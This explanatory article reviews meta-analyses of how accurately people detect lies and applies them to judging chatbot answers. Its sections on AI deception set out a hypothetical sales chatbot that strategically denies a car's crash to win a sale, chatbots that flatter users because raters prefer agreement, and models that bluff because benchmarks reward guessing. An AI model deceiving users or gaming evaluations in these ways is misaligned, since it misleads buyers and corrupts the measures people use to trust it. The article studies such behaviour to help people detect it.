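# Human lie detection and the prospects of noticing deception by AI systems

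## Deception, lie detection and how accuracy is measured

In psychology, lie detection means judging from someone's words, voice or behaviour whether that person is trying to mislead. Researchers have run experiments on it since at least 1941. People who judge strangers do only a little better than guessing. They are right about 54% of the time, according to the average across 206 documents in Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006).

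Chatbot users face a version of the same problem. They have no face or voice to judge, only fluent, friendly text that may be accurate, mistaken or misleading. Whether they could tell which from its tone or wording depends a good deal on what "misleading" means when the writer is a machine, and on what an accuracy figure like 54% measures.

### Lies, omissions and other deception

If a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident, and the seller knows that it has but answers "No accidents," the seller is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it.

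Under this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the man happens to be in the cemetery and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied, though what he said was true. A seller who mistakenly believes the car is undamaged can say so without lying.

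Deception includes more than lying. To deceive is traditionally defined as causing a false belief on purpose, which doesn't require a false statement. Someone selling a car that has been in a crash can talk about its new tyres and never mention the crash, which is deception by omission. He can also say, truthfully, that the car passed its inspection last month and let the buyer infer that it has never crashed, which philosophers call paltering. Some writers use "lie" to cover deliberate silence as well, but the narrower usage is more common. The communication researcher Levine (2014) follows it, defining a lie as deception that uses a statement the teller knows to be false. Levine adds that honest communication need not be accurate or complete, as long as it has no deceptive purpose.

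### Deception by a language model

A chatbot runs on a language model, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes as simply a probability distribution over sequences of words or other strings of characters. In practice, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the chatbot writes by picking one piece after another. Developers first fit these probabilities to a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train the model further so that it converses usefully.

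Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this further training. In a common form of it, people rate or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they approve of. Those answers are not always true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. A warm and assured tone is therefore at least partly a product of training, and there is no obvious reason for it to fade when the content is false. Experiments are needed to find out whether other features of the wording change.

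Suppose a chatbot answers in the car seller's place. It has no accident record for this car, but it writes "No accidents" because that is a typical answer to a question about accidents, and the answer is wrong. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces by error, with no sign that the model represents the truth and departs from it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to both stages of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthday facts. Later training could in principle teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. But most of the tests developers use to measure progress give a point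 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues compare the result with students who bluff in an exam, and observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Readers may well mistake an exact date for a sign of knowledge.

Deception is harder to define for a model than hallucination, because the traditional definition refers to intentions and people disagree about whether models have them. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the problem by defining deception by behaviour. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it really believes or wants anything. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), sets intention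 aside too, but adds the condition that the deceived person acts in a way that benefits the system. Under these definitions, deception differs from hallucination in the direction of its errors. For example, a car-selling chatbot that is only guessing will sometimes invent a crash that never happened, even though this makes the car harder to sell, while a deceptive chatbot's errors will tend to favour the sale.

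The behavioural definition is broad. Park and colleagues include chatbots that agree with whatever the user thinks, and even models that repeat popular misconceptions because their training text contained them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want a narrower definition because they worry most about a system that works to defeat the people checking it. They distinguish strategic deception from error, hallucination, and false statements that a model makes without aiming to mislead anyone.

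Most experiments with deceptive models fall somewhere in between and use *instructed deception*, in which the model deceives because its prompt (the text it receives before it answers, part of which the user may never see) tells or permits it to. Suppose the car dealer has written in the prompt, "Tell customers that all our cars are accident-free." The chatbot has the crash on file and answers "No accidents." The buyer ends up believing something false, but one can reasonably doubt that the chatbot is the deceiver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can lie to others through a machine, and it seems natural to say the dealer is doing that. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model may be treating the prompt as a script, like an actor who speaks false lines with no wish to fool the audience.

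*Strategic deception* is deception that a model uses without being told to, because it serves a goal the model is pursuing. In this version, the dealer's prompt reads only "Sell as many cars as you can." The chatbot has the crash on file but answers "No accidents" because that makes the sale more likely.

A single reply is poor evidence that deception is strategic. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes too. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it stops when the owner is plainly sceptical, the first explanation becomes somewhat more likely, and if it keeps whining, the second does. A researcher could test the chatbot in the same way by having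 the buyer attach the accident report to the question. If the chatbot still replies "No accidents", a fixed habit looks more likely than a strategy.

### Falsehood, intent and identity

The buyer reads the same two words in the hallucinated, the instructed and the strategic case. Looking the car up in an accident register would show that they are false, but not whether the chatbot was guessing or hiding something, because that depends on what information it had and how it used it. Judging whether a statement is false and judging whether the speaker means to mislead are therefore separate tasks that need separate evidence.

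Looking instead for known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model itself takes to be true, would still miss some deception. A chatbot that mentions last month's inspection but leaves out the crash has said nothing false, so a detector of known falsehoods would not flag it. Smith and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they suggest that such a detector would catch every case of strategic deception, along with some harmless falsehoods.

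People also confuse both tasks with a third, telling whether the speaker is a machine. This is the task in a Turing test, where a judge chats by text and decides whether the partner is human. A chatbot that signs itself "Dave from sales" might describe the car accurately and still deceive the buyer about who is writing. A buyer who knows that Dave is a program still doesn't know about the crash. Skill at one of these judgements may not carry over to the others, so it matters which one an experiment tested.

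### The standard laboratory study

The 54% figure concerns intent to mislead, and nearly all the evidence behind it comes from one kind of experiment. In the usual form, described in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), participants, typically college students, tell the truth or lie about their attitudes or about something they have seen or done, and other participants watch the recordings and judge who is lying. Bond and DePaulo call the first group senders, their statements messages, and the judges receivers. In a typical study in their collection, 41 receivers each judged 16 messages from 16 different senders, and the typical message lasted 52 seconds. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which receivers knew the sender, had training or used an aid such as a polygraph.

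*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes a version that was more interactive than most because participants sat in a circle and judged each other face to face. They first filled in a survey of their opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places, so the researchers had a record of the truth. On each turn, one participant picked up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spoke for about 20 seconds. The others marked "Truth" or "Lie". The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

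Critics object that such lies are not much like real ones. The experimenter has approved them, little happens to a sender who fails, and in most studies the receiver cannot ask questions. Some go further and argue that a sender who lies on instruction is only following orders, a doubt that also applies to instructed deception in AI models. Wright and colleagues reply that jobs, families and social obligations often demand lies in ordinary life too. They also point out that letting people choose when to lie creates its own problem, since they may lie only when they feel sure of getting away with it.

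Unlike these receivers, someone reading a chatbot's answer has no face or voice to go by, but she can ask a follow-up question or look the answer up.

In most of these studies, exactly half the messages are lies, so guessing yields 50% accuracy on average. Lies are less common in most conversation, and Levine builds on this difference in his truth-default theory of why people believe one another.

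### Measures of accuracy

Take two invented receivers, Ana and Ben, who each judge 100 lies and 100 truths.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on lies (lies called "lie") | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy on truths (truths called "true") | 70% | 96% |
| Percentage correct | 55% | 53% |
| Share of all messages called "true" | 65% | 93% |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Best accuracy without bias, Φ(d′/2) | 55.4% | 59.3% |

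*Percentage correct* is the share of all messages that a receiver classifies correctly. When half the messages are lies, as here, it equals the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. Both receivers do much better on truths because they call most messages true, not because they are especially good at recognising honesty. A receiver who calls most messages true will be right about most truths and wrong about most lies. *Truth bias*, which is extreme in Ben's case, is the tendency to judge more than half of the messages true when half are lies.

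The percentage of correct judgments reflects both this bias and skill. If 10 messages in 100 were lies, a receiver who called everything true would score 90% without any ability to tell lies from truths. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend a measure from signal detection theory, which separates skill from bias.

Imagine that each message leaves the receiver with an impression of how dishonest it seems, and that these impressions lie along a line. Those from truths scatter around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Those from lies scatter just as widely around a point somewhat higher up. The distance between the two centres is *d′* ("d-prime"). The receiver says "lie" whenever an impression passes some threshold k. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z for the reverse operation, from a share back to a point on the line. Then:

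- the share of lies called "lie" is H = Φ(d′ − k);
- the share of truths called "lie" is F = Φ(−k);
- so z(H) − z(F) = (d′ − k) + k = d′.

The threshold cancels, so d′ does not depend on bias in this model. The measure of bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which equals k − d′/2. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* explains that a positive c means a bias towards answering "true". Wright and colleagues give the same formula but mistakenly reverse the meaning of its sign. Ana's c is 0.39 and Ben's is 1.52.

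If half the messages are lies, the receiver's accuracy is ½[Φ(d′ − k) + Φ(k)]. Accuracy is highest, at Φ(d′/2), when the threshold k is midway between the two centres (k = d′/2), which is where an unbiased receiver sets it. An unbiased receiver who is right 54% of the time therefore has a d′ of about 0.20, which means the two bell curves overlap almost entirely.

Ben is the better judge on this measure, although his percentage correct is lower. He seldom says "lie", but he is right 10 of the 14 times he does, while Ana is right 40 times out of 70. A d′ like his calls for caution, though, because it rests on very few "lie" verdicts. If he had called six truths lies instead of four, his d′ would have dropped to 0.27, the same as Ana's.

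In some experiments, receivers give a rating instead of a verdict, and researchers report *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. If truths average 4.6 on a seven-point honesty scale, lies average 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.4. Researchers also use *d* for cues, such as how much higher liars' voices are than truth-tellers'. This statistic is not interchangeable with d′. Where they could, Bond and DePaulo divided by the spread among receivers judging the same kind of message, so their *d* expresses accuracy relative to how much receivers differ from one another.

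Automatic detectors usually give each statement a score, and the common measure of their accuracy is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three truths 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the lie scores higher than the truth in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Under the bell-curve model the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), which would give Ana 0.58 and Ben 0.63. The AUC measures only how well a detector ranks statements. Anyone who wants to act on the scores still has to choose a threshold, and the number of honest statements flagged depends on that threshold and on how common lies are.

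## Meta-analyses of how accurately people detect lies

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into an average, then compares the studies to find out what raises or lowers it. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis covered 133 published and 73 unpublished reports, in which 24,483 receivers judged 4,435 senders. In 292 samples the receivers gave a verdict of "lie" or "truth", and average accuracy across those samples was 53.98%. Journals tend to favour striking results, so the unpublished reports are a useful check. The averages were nearly the same when weighted for precision, at 53.2% in published work and 53.8% in unpublished work.

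Receivers correctly classified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies, so they did slightly worse than chance on lies. In samples that judged equal numbers of lies and truths, 56% of "lie" verdicts were right, compared with 54% of "true" verdicts.

Average accuracy ranged from 31% in the lowest-scoring sample to 73% in the highest, but small samples produce extreme averages by luck. When Bond and DePaulo plotted each sample's average against its number of judgements, the averages varied widely among samples with few judgements and were closer to the overall average among samples with many. The sample with the most judgements (10,304, from 161 receivers) averaged 54.3%. The standard deviation of the sample averages was 6.1 percentage points, and Bond and DePaulo estimate that it would still be about 4.5 points without the luck of which receivers took part. Some experimental conditions therefore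 make lies easier to spot than others, within a narrow range.

### Why the same result looks poor and respectable

Earlier reviews had measured accuracy as an effect size and reported values of *d* between 0.86 and 1.14. Bond and DePaulo found a *d* of about 0.40 across all their samples. That is less than half the earlier figures, but larger than about 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 lines of research in social psychology. They call the ability to detect lies "nontrivial" but also compare it to flipping a coin.

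Both descriptions fit the data. Receivers judged 61% of truths and 52% of lies to be true, a gap of 9 percentage points. Since *d* divides this gap by the spread among receivers, a value of about 0.4 implies a spread of roughly 22 points. Some receivers believe nearly everything and others believe very little. The gap is a fair-sized fraction of that spread, but it is still a small improvement on guessing for someone deciding whether to believe a particular message.

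The spread also depends on the length of the test. Suppose every receiver has the same 61% chance of believing any given truth. If each judges eight truths, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points through luck alone. With 80 truths each, the standard deviation falls to about 5 points. A longer test can therefore raise *d* considerably without anyone getting better at spotting lies.

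The average d′, which does not depend on how much receivers differ, was 0.24. This corresponds to a best possible accuracy of 54.8%. Receivers in the samples that allowed this calculation scored 54.5%, so truth bias barely lowered their accuracy when half the messages were lies. If they had been told to be more suspicious, they would have caught more lies but also disbelieved about as many additional truths.

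### Face, voice and written text

Bond and DePaulo then compared experiments that differed in how the message reached receivers, how senders prepared it and who judged it. The averages below give more weight to more precise results.

| Condition | Correct verdicts | Messages called "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |
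| Sender has no special motivation | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Sender has a motivation to succeed | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| Sender has no time to prepare | 53.2% | 56.3% |
| Sender has time to prepare | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Sender talks with the receiver | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Sender talks with someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Non-expert receivers | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Expert receivers | 54.5% | 52.3% |

Studies in different rows may also differ in other ways, such as how convincing their senders were. Experiments that changed only one condition are better evidence, and 50 studies varied only the medium. Receivers who watched silent video did worse than those who also had sound (*d* = 0.44) and those who had only sound (*d* = 0.37). Seeing only the face or only the body did not help.

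A written transcript is the closest thing in this collection to a chatbot's answer. In ten experimental comparisons, receivers who read a transcript did better than receivers who watched silent video (*d* = 0.28). They did not differ significantly from receivers who heard the message, with or without a picture. Bond and DePaulo give no percentage for transcripts, and with so few comparisons they could have missed a modest disadvantage. Still, the result suggests that people reading text lose little by missing the speaker's face and voice, and that most of the limited useful information was in the words.

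Readers were also less trusting than receivers who had video with sound, calling fewer messages true in five comparisons (*d* = 0.32). These data don't show that the extra scepticism made their judgements more accurate.

It is less certain how far this finding applies to chatbots. The transcripts in these studies record people who knew the truth and had to decide what to say. That effort may have left traces in their wording that a language model does not leave. The finding makes it less likely that chatbot users' main difficulty in detecting deception is that they can't see a face, but it doesn't establish how much a chatbot's wording helps them detect it.

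### Preparation and conversation

In 24 comparisons from 15 studies, receivers were slightly less accurate when senders had planned their messages (*d* = 0.14), although the table, which mixes different studies, shows no such pattern. Earlier exposure to the sender had a larger effect. In 21 comparisons, receivers who had already seen the sender averaged 55.9% accuracy, against 52.3% for those who had not.

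Talking with the sender made receivers more trusting without making them more accurate. Conversation partners judged senders truthful 65% of the time, and five studies that compared partners with onlookers directly also found partners more trusting (*d* = 0.26). Across eleven studies, partners and onlookers did not differ significantly in accuracy. Skilful questioning can do more to expose a lie than merely taking part in a conversation.

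Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to say "lie" because it amounts to calling the other person a liar, a serious accusation against someone they have just been talking to. A chatbot user, too, is always judging something she has been talking to. She may be less embarrassed to accuse a machine, but that would mainly make her say "lie" more often. It would not by itself help her tell lies from truths.

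### Professionals and "wizards"

In 20 comparisons where professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists judged the same messages as other people, the professionals were no better at detecting lies (*d* = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.06). This interval rules out any large advantage. Professionals do score about a point higher in the table, but that difference disappears when Bond and DePaulo adjust for the other conditions. Another meta-analysis from 2006, covering 108 studies, found no significant difference in accuracy between professionals (55.5%) and other people (54.2%). Accuracy was also not significantly related to age, education, experience or confidence.

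Results are similar when adults judge children. *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* combines 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged 1,858 children. Average accuracy was again 54%, which is slightly but significantly above chance, despite the title. Adults correctly classified 63.8% of truths and 47.5% of lies. Professionals such as teachers and social workers slightly outperformed other adults. More confident judgements were also slightly more accurate, but not by enough to make confidence a good guide.

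The lack of difference between groups could hide large differences between individuals. Bond and DePaulo examined this possibility in a separate 2008 analysis. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, they concluded that virtually everyone detects lies at about chance level, while senders differ noticeably in how easy they are to read. Whether receivers judged someone to be lying depended heavily on how credible that person seemed, rather than on whether the person was honest. People will therefore suspect an honest person who seems shifty and trust a liar who seems sincere. A chatbot trained to sound friendly and assured may resemble the sincere-seeming liar, since its manner can make it credible whatever it says.

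People can easily mistake luck for individual skill in these experiments. If everyone has the same 54% chance of judging a message correctly, and each person judges 16 messages, their scores will still have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Someone who scores 75% may feel gifted, but they would probably score closer to 54% if they repeated the test.

This problem is central to a dispute about supposed lie-detection "wizards". *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999), by the psychologists Paul Ekman, Maureen O'Sullivan and Mark Frank, reported high accuracy in three professional groups, two from law enforcement and one of selected clinical psychologists. The participants watched videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. O'Sullivan and Ekman then searched for exceptional individuals and by 2004 claimed to have found 29. A page published by the University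 of San Francisco, where O'Sullivan taught, defines the wizards as people who can detect a lie from video at least 80% of the time on average. On the same page, O'Sullivan likens some of them to Olympic athletes.

The researchers had drawn their candidates from about 12,000 professionals. If 12,000 people guessed every answer on a ten-item test, about 650 would score 80% or more. A single high score is therefore weak evidence of skill, and further tests are needed to distinguish skill from luck. The wizards had passed three tests, which is stronger evidence, but we can't work out how many people would pass all three by chance without knowing how many took them and how they were selected.

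Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On lie detection "Wizards"*, argued that chance could explain the 29 wizards. They tried two calculations, which led to different conclusions. They considered one more defensible because it accounted for how people got into the later tests, which depended on what they reported about their own earlier performance. Under that calculation, chance would produce 29 wizards if 114 of the 12,000 professionals had completed all three tests. The conclusion is sensitive to the details of the selection, which is a good reason not to treat the existence of wizards as established, although it does not prove that nobody has the skill.

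O'Sullivan replied that the criticism addressed a description of the project's early stages. Charles Bond later objected to how the group had scored and reported results in its other studies. Ekman and his colleagues rejected his claims in *Scoring and reporting*, saying they rested on a distorted reading of an unpublished manuscript.

Gary Bond (not Charles Bond) offers better evidence for the wizards in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008). He showed videotaped statements by paroled felons to 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students, and planned to assess any experts twice, using four tests. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment. Even if their skill was real, fewer than one participant in a hundred had it. Confidence is at best a weak guide to accuracy, so people who believe they have this skill should not rely on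 that belief.

### Training

Training may help ordinary people detect lies better. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained control group. On average, training raised accuracy by *g* = 0.33, where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples.

Participants in these studies judged about 20 messages each. If luck accounts for all the differences among their scores, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. An improvement of 0.33 standard deviations is then a little under 4 points, which would take someone from 54% to about 58%. The true gain from training may be somewhat higher, because people's scores probably vary for other reasons too, but most mistakes would remain. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20).

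Eleven studies gave separate results for lies and truths. Accuracy on lies rose by 0.42, while accuracy on truths hardly changed (0.06), so the average gain does not seem to be merely the result of greater suspicion. Training programmes that concentrated on signs of lying improved accuracy only on lies, while those that concentrated on signs of truth improved accuracy on truths by 0.78, though only four studies provided this result.

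The subject matter of the training mattered as well:

| What participants received | Studies | Improvement in accuracy (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether their verdicts were right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Lessons on behaviour and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Lessons on the content of statements | 7 | 0.65 |

The content lessons are the most relevant to readers of text. They taught people to look for features such as logical structure, plentiful detail and reports of conversations, on the theory that accounts of remembered experiences differ in quality from invented ones. On the same rough conversion, an improvement of 0.65 would raise someone's accuracy from 54% to about 61%.

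That theory gives no clear reason to expect the lessons to work on a chatbot, because a chatbot answering a question about a used car has no memory of a crash to describe. Looking for detail could even mislead users, since hallucinated answers are often specific too. Users would need evidence that these rules work on chatbots before adopting them.

Training in facial expressions has done less well. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, by Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, examined a commercial-style claim that people can catch liars by learning to recognise micro-expressions, very brief expressions that may betray a hidden emotion. The study randomly assigned 90 people to the training, a bogus alternative or no training, then had everyone judge five videos. The people trained in micro-expressions did not outperform the others. Five videos per person is a coarse test, but the result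 fits Bond and DePaulo's data, in which seeing the face helped little.

Training also cannot help when liars and truth-tellers behave alike. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* attributes the limits on accuracy mainly to weak behavioural differences between the two groups, and concludes that increasing those differences would help more than teaching people which ones to look for.

### High stakes and outside evidence

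The main objection to this research is that laboratory lies have low stakes. A murder suspect has far more to lose than a student in an experiment, and his fear or guilt might show. If so, the 54% figure would underestimate how accurately people can detect high-stakes lies.

Bond and DePaulo tested part of this argument by looking at senders' motivation to succeed. In 42 comparisons from 20 studies, receivers told lies from truths more accurately when senders were more motivated to be believed, but the effect was small (*d* = 0.17). Earlier exposure to the sender had a *d* of 0.24 and raised accuracy by less than four percentage points, so on the same scale, higher motivation would raise it by two or three. Across the whole collection, accuracy was practically the same whether or not senders had a special motivation.

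Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. Receivers watching silent video called 54% of messages true when senders had no special motivation, but only 47% when they had one. Bond and DePaulo argue that people expect liars to be anxious and ashamed, and that a truthful speaker who fears being disbelieved can look that way too. High stakes may therefore lead to more accusations against honest people as well as liars, which is a serious problem for the idea that fear gives liars away.

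Rewards in an experiment are still a poor substitute for the threat of prison. Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies and deception in criminal interrogations, and they say that detection rates for high-stakes lies remain within a few points of 50%. They give no separate average for the most serious cases, so this claim is less secure than the overall figure of 54%. Even if stronger fear did expose human liars, raising the stakes might not expose a chatbot, because the argument depends on the liar having an emotion it cannot hide.

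The receivers in these experiments also had to decide on the spot, which seems a more important limitation for everyday judgements. They could not check a document, consult a witness or wait to see whether the story held up, and they usually knew nothing about what the sender stood to gain. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that this leaves out much of how people detect lies in ordinary life. People asked how they discovered a lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They more often describe physical evidence or information from someone else, which may have taken days or months to reach them. Bond and DePaulo allow that receivers with such information might one day exceed 90% accuracy, which no sample in their collection came close to.

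## Studies of what distinguishes lies from truths

People who have only a statement to go on may miss lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, or because liars and honest people behave so similarly that there is little to see.

### Why researchers expected lies to show

Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, groups the main accounts of lie detection together as "cue theories" because they share a line of reasoning. Lying puts a person in a different psychological state from telling the truth, the state affects behaviour, and an observer can work back from the behaviour to the lie. The theories differ over which state matters. Take the car seller who hides a crash:

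- Arousal: his body reacts to the lie, so his pupils widen and his voice rises.
- Felt emotion: he is afraid of being caught, feels guilty or enjoys fooling the buyer, and some of this shows.
- Mental effort: he has to invent a history for the car and keep it consistent, so he answers slowly, pauses or says less.
- Attempted control: he tries to look honest, and the result seems stiff or rehearsed.

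Ekman's approach centers on emotion and goes back to a 1969 paper with Wallace Friesen. Its main idea is the *leakage hypothesis*, that a liar cannot fully suppress a strong emotion, so traces of it escape through the face, body or voice. Charles Darwin had suggested in 1872 that strong emotions are hard to hold back. The objection that laboratory stakes are too low depends on this hypothesis, since Frank and Ekman argued in 1997 that high stakes are what make a liar's emotions strong.

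The four mechanisms don't always predict the same behaviour. Fear might make the seller fidget, while concentration or self-control might keep him still. The mechanisms can also affect honest people, who may be nervous, choose their words carefully and try to make a good impression. Whether anything similar happens in a language model is a separate question.

Levine complains that cue theories are hard to prove wrong. If an experiment finds no signs of emotion, a defender of the leakage hypothesis can answer that the stakes were too low, and sometimes the only evidence for this is that no signs appeared.

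### The size of the differences

The most comprehensive test of these predictions is a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which collected 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues relate to lying. Most of the cues had little or no relation to it. The table gives some of the results that Levine lists for cues with at least ten studies. A positive *d* means that liars showed more of the cue. The last column gives the best accuracy someone could reach with that cue alone, calculated with the bell-curve formula Φ(d/2), ignoring the sign of *d*.

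| Cue | Studies | *d* | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 24 | −0.30 | 56% |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | +0.30 | 56% |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | +0.27 | 55% |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 | 54% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 | 53% |
| Blinking | 17 | +0.07 | 51% |
| Length of response | 49 | −0.03 | 51% |
| Delay before answering | 32 | +0.02 | 50% |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 | 50% |
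| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |

Of the 26 cues with this much evidence, only eight differed significantly between lies and truths. For six of those eight, the size of the difference also varied significantly across studies. Someone who judged only by vocal pitch, and knew the best cutoff to use, would detect lies about as well as the average person does.

The evidence that liars are more aroused is the most consistent. Pitch and pupil size (*d* = 0.39) are the only cues Levine found significant in every meta-analysis that examined them. The evidence that lying takes more mental effort is mixed. Liars did not take noticeably longer to answer or pause more often, although mental effort would be expected to cause both. They did give less detail, which could reflect the difficulty of inventing things or a wish to avoid claims that someone could check.

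Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used published data and simulations to argue that selective publication, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many of these already small differences.

Suppose, for example, that liars pause more than honest people, but only by *d* = 0.1. A researcher who compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers will get a statistically significant result only if the sample difference reaches about 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be at least six times as large as the real difference, and some will point in the wrong direction. Averaging three or four such studies will not recover the real difference.

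The history of the research fits Luke's argument. A 1981 meta-analysis put the effect for pitch at 2.26 and for pupil size at 1.49, several times the 2003 figures. Levine also found that the most-studied cues tended to have the smallest effects. That pattern might have another explanation, since blinks and posture shifts are easy to count and so attract many studies, while impressions such as uncertainty may be more informative. The decline in the effect of the same cue as evidence accumulated is harder to explain away.

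### The lens model

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, tested whether people fail to detect lies because they rely on the wrong signs or because the signs are weak. It used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study judgements about things people cannot observe directly, such as a doctor's diagnosis of cancer from symptoms. Here, the model places the cues between the sender's honesty and the receiver's verdict.

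Each cue has a *validity*, which is its correlation with lying, and a *utilisation*, which is its correlation with being judged a liar. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* took validities from DePaulo's data and gathered utilisations from 153 samples of senders. These are some of the results:

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
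|---|---|---|
| Detail | −.20 | −.37 |
| Logical structure | −.16 | −.34 |
| Plausibility | −.11 | −.47 |
| Sounding uncertain | .14 | .43 |
| Looking away | .05 | .28 |
| Seeming competent | −.02 | −.59 |

People seem not to know what their judgements about lying rest on, so asking them is a poor way to find out. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avert their gaze. Such answers support the explanation that people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong signs. But when people actually judged senders, eye contact was only weakly related to their verdicts (−.15). The verdicts were much more strongly related to whether the sender seemed competent, plausible and sure.

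The cues that people used overlapped a good deal with the valid ones. Across 57 cues, how closely a cue was related to lying had a correlation of .59 with how closely it was related to receivers' verdicts. In 25 samples where researchers had measured both relationships for the same senders, the average correlation was .72, although individual samples ranged from −.68 to .97. The two relationships differed significantly for 22 cues, all of which were more closely related to the verdicts than to lying. Receivers did not mistake a real sign of honesty for a sign of lying, or the reverse, for any of the 57 cues.

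Hartwig and Bond then worked out what limits accuracy, using sets of cues instead of single ones:

1. They took statistical predictions of who was lying, based on the cues that each study had measured. The predictions had a correlation of .36 with the truth.
2. They took similar predictions of whom receivers would judge to be lying. These had a correlation of .63 with the actual judgements, so receivers used the cues fairly consistently.
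3. They defined the *match* as the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if receivers combine the cues exactly as the best prediction of lying would.

If the errors in the two predictions are unrelated, accuracy is the product of the three numbers. Hartwig and Bond could not calculate the match from individual studies, but they had the typical correlation between verdicts and the truth, .21, from the earlier meta-analysis. So they solved for it:

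match = .21 / (.36 × .63) = .93

The equation also shows how much accuracy would improve if one factor were perfect and the other two stayed the same. A perfect match would raise the accuracy correlation only from .21 to .23, while perfect consistency would raise it to .33 and perfectly informative cues to .59. Hartwig and Bond therefore conclude that weak cues are the main obstacle. In other fields, where cues predict the thing being judged with an average correlation of .80, human accuracy averages .56.

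The figure of .93 is uncertain because it combines averages from different sets of studies and assumes that receivers notice nothing useful beyond the cues that researchers measured. If receivers do notice other useful cues, the errors in the two predictions will be correlated, and some of the receivers' accuracy will come from those cues. Hartwig and Bond calculate that error correlations of the size found in other fields would put the match between .73 and .86. Even with a match of .73, learning to weigh the measured cues perfectly would raise accuracy only to about .27, so the conclusion still holds.

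Competence is an exception to the claim that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. How competent a sender seemed was the cue most strongly related to receivers' verdicts, but it was almost unrelated to whether the sender was lying, although the latter result comes from only three studies with 90 senders. If people judge text in the same way, a chatbot could seem more credible just because it writes fluently.

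### Making lies easier to see

If the signs are weak, a questioner can try to strengthen them, for example by making lying harder. When researchers asked people to tell their story in reverse order, cues to deception became more pronounced and observers judged the stories more accurately.

Interviewers can also hold back evidence. In a 2005 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, all participants touched a briefcase and some stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, thieves and innocent people both gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something, and observers could not tell them apart. When the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, thieves often said they had not been near it.

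This method exposes liars when their answers contradict a known fact, and their manner hardly matters. A car buyer who has the accident report could use it by asking the seller about crashes before mentioning the report.

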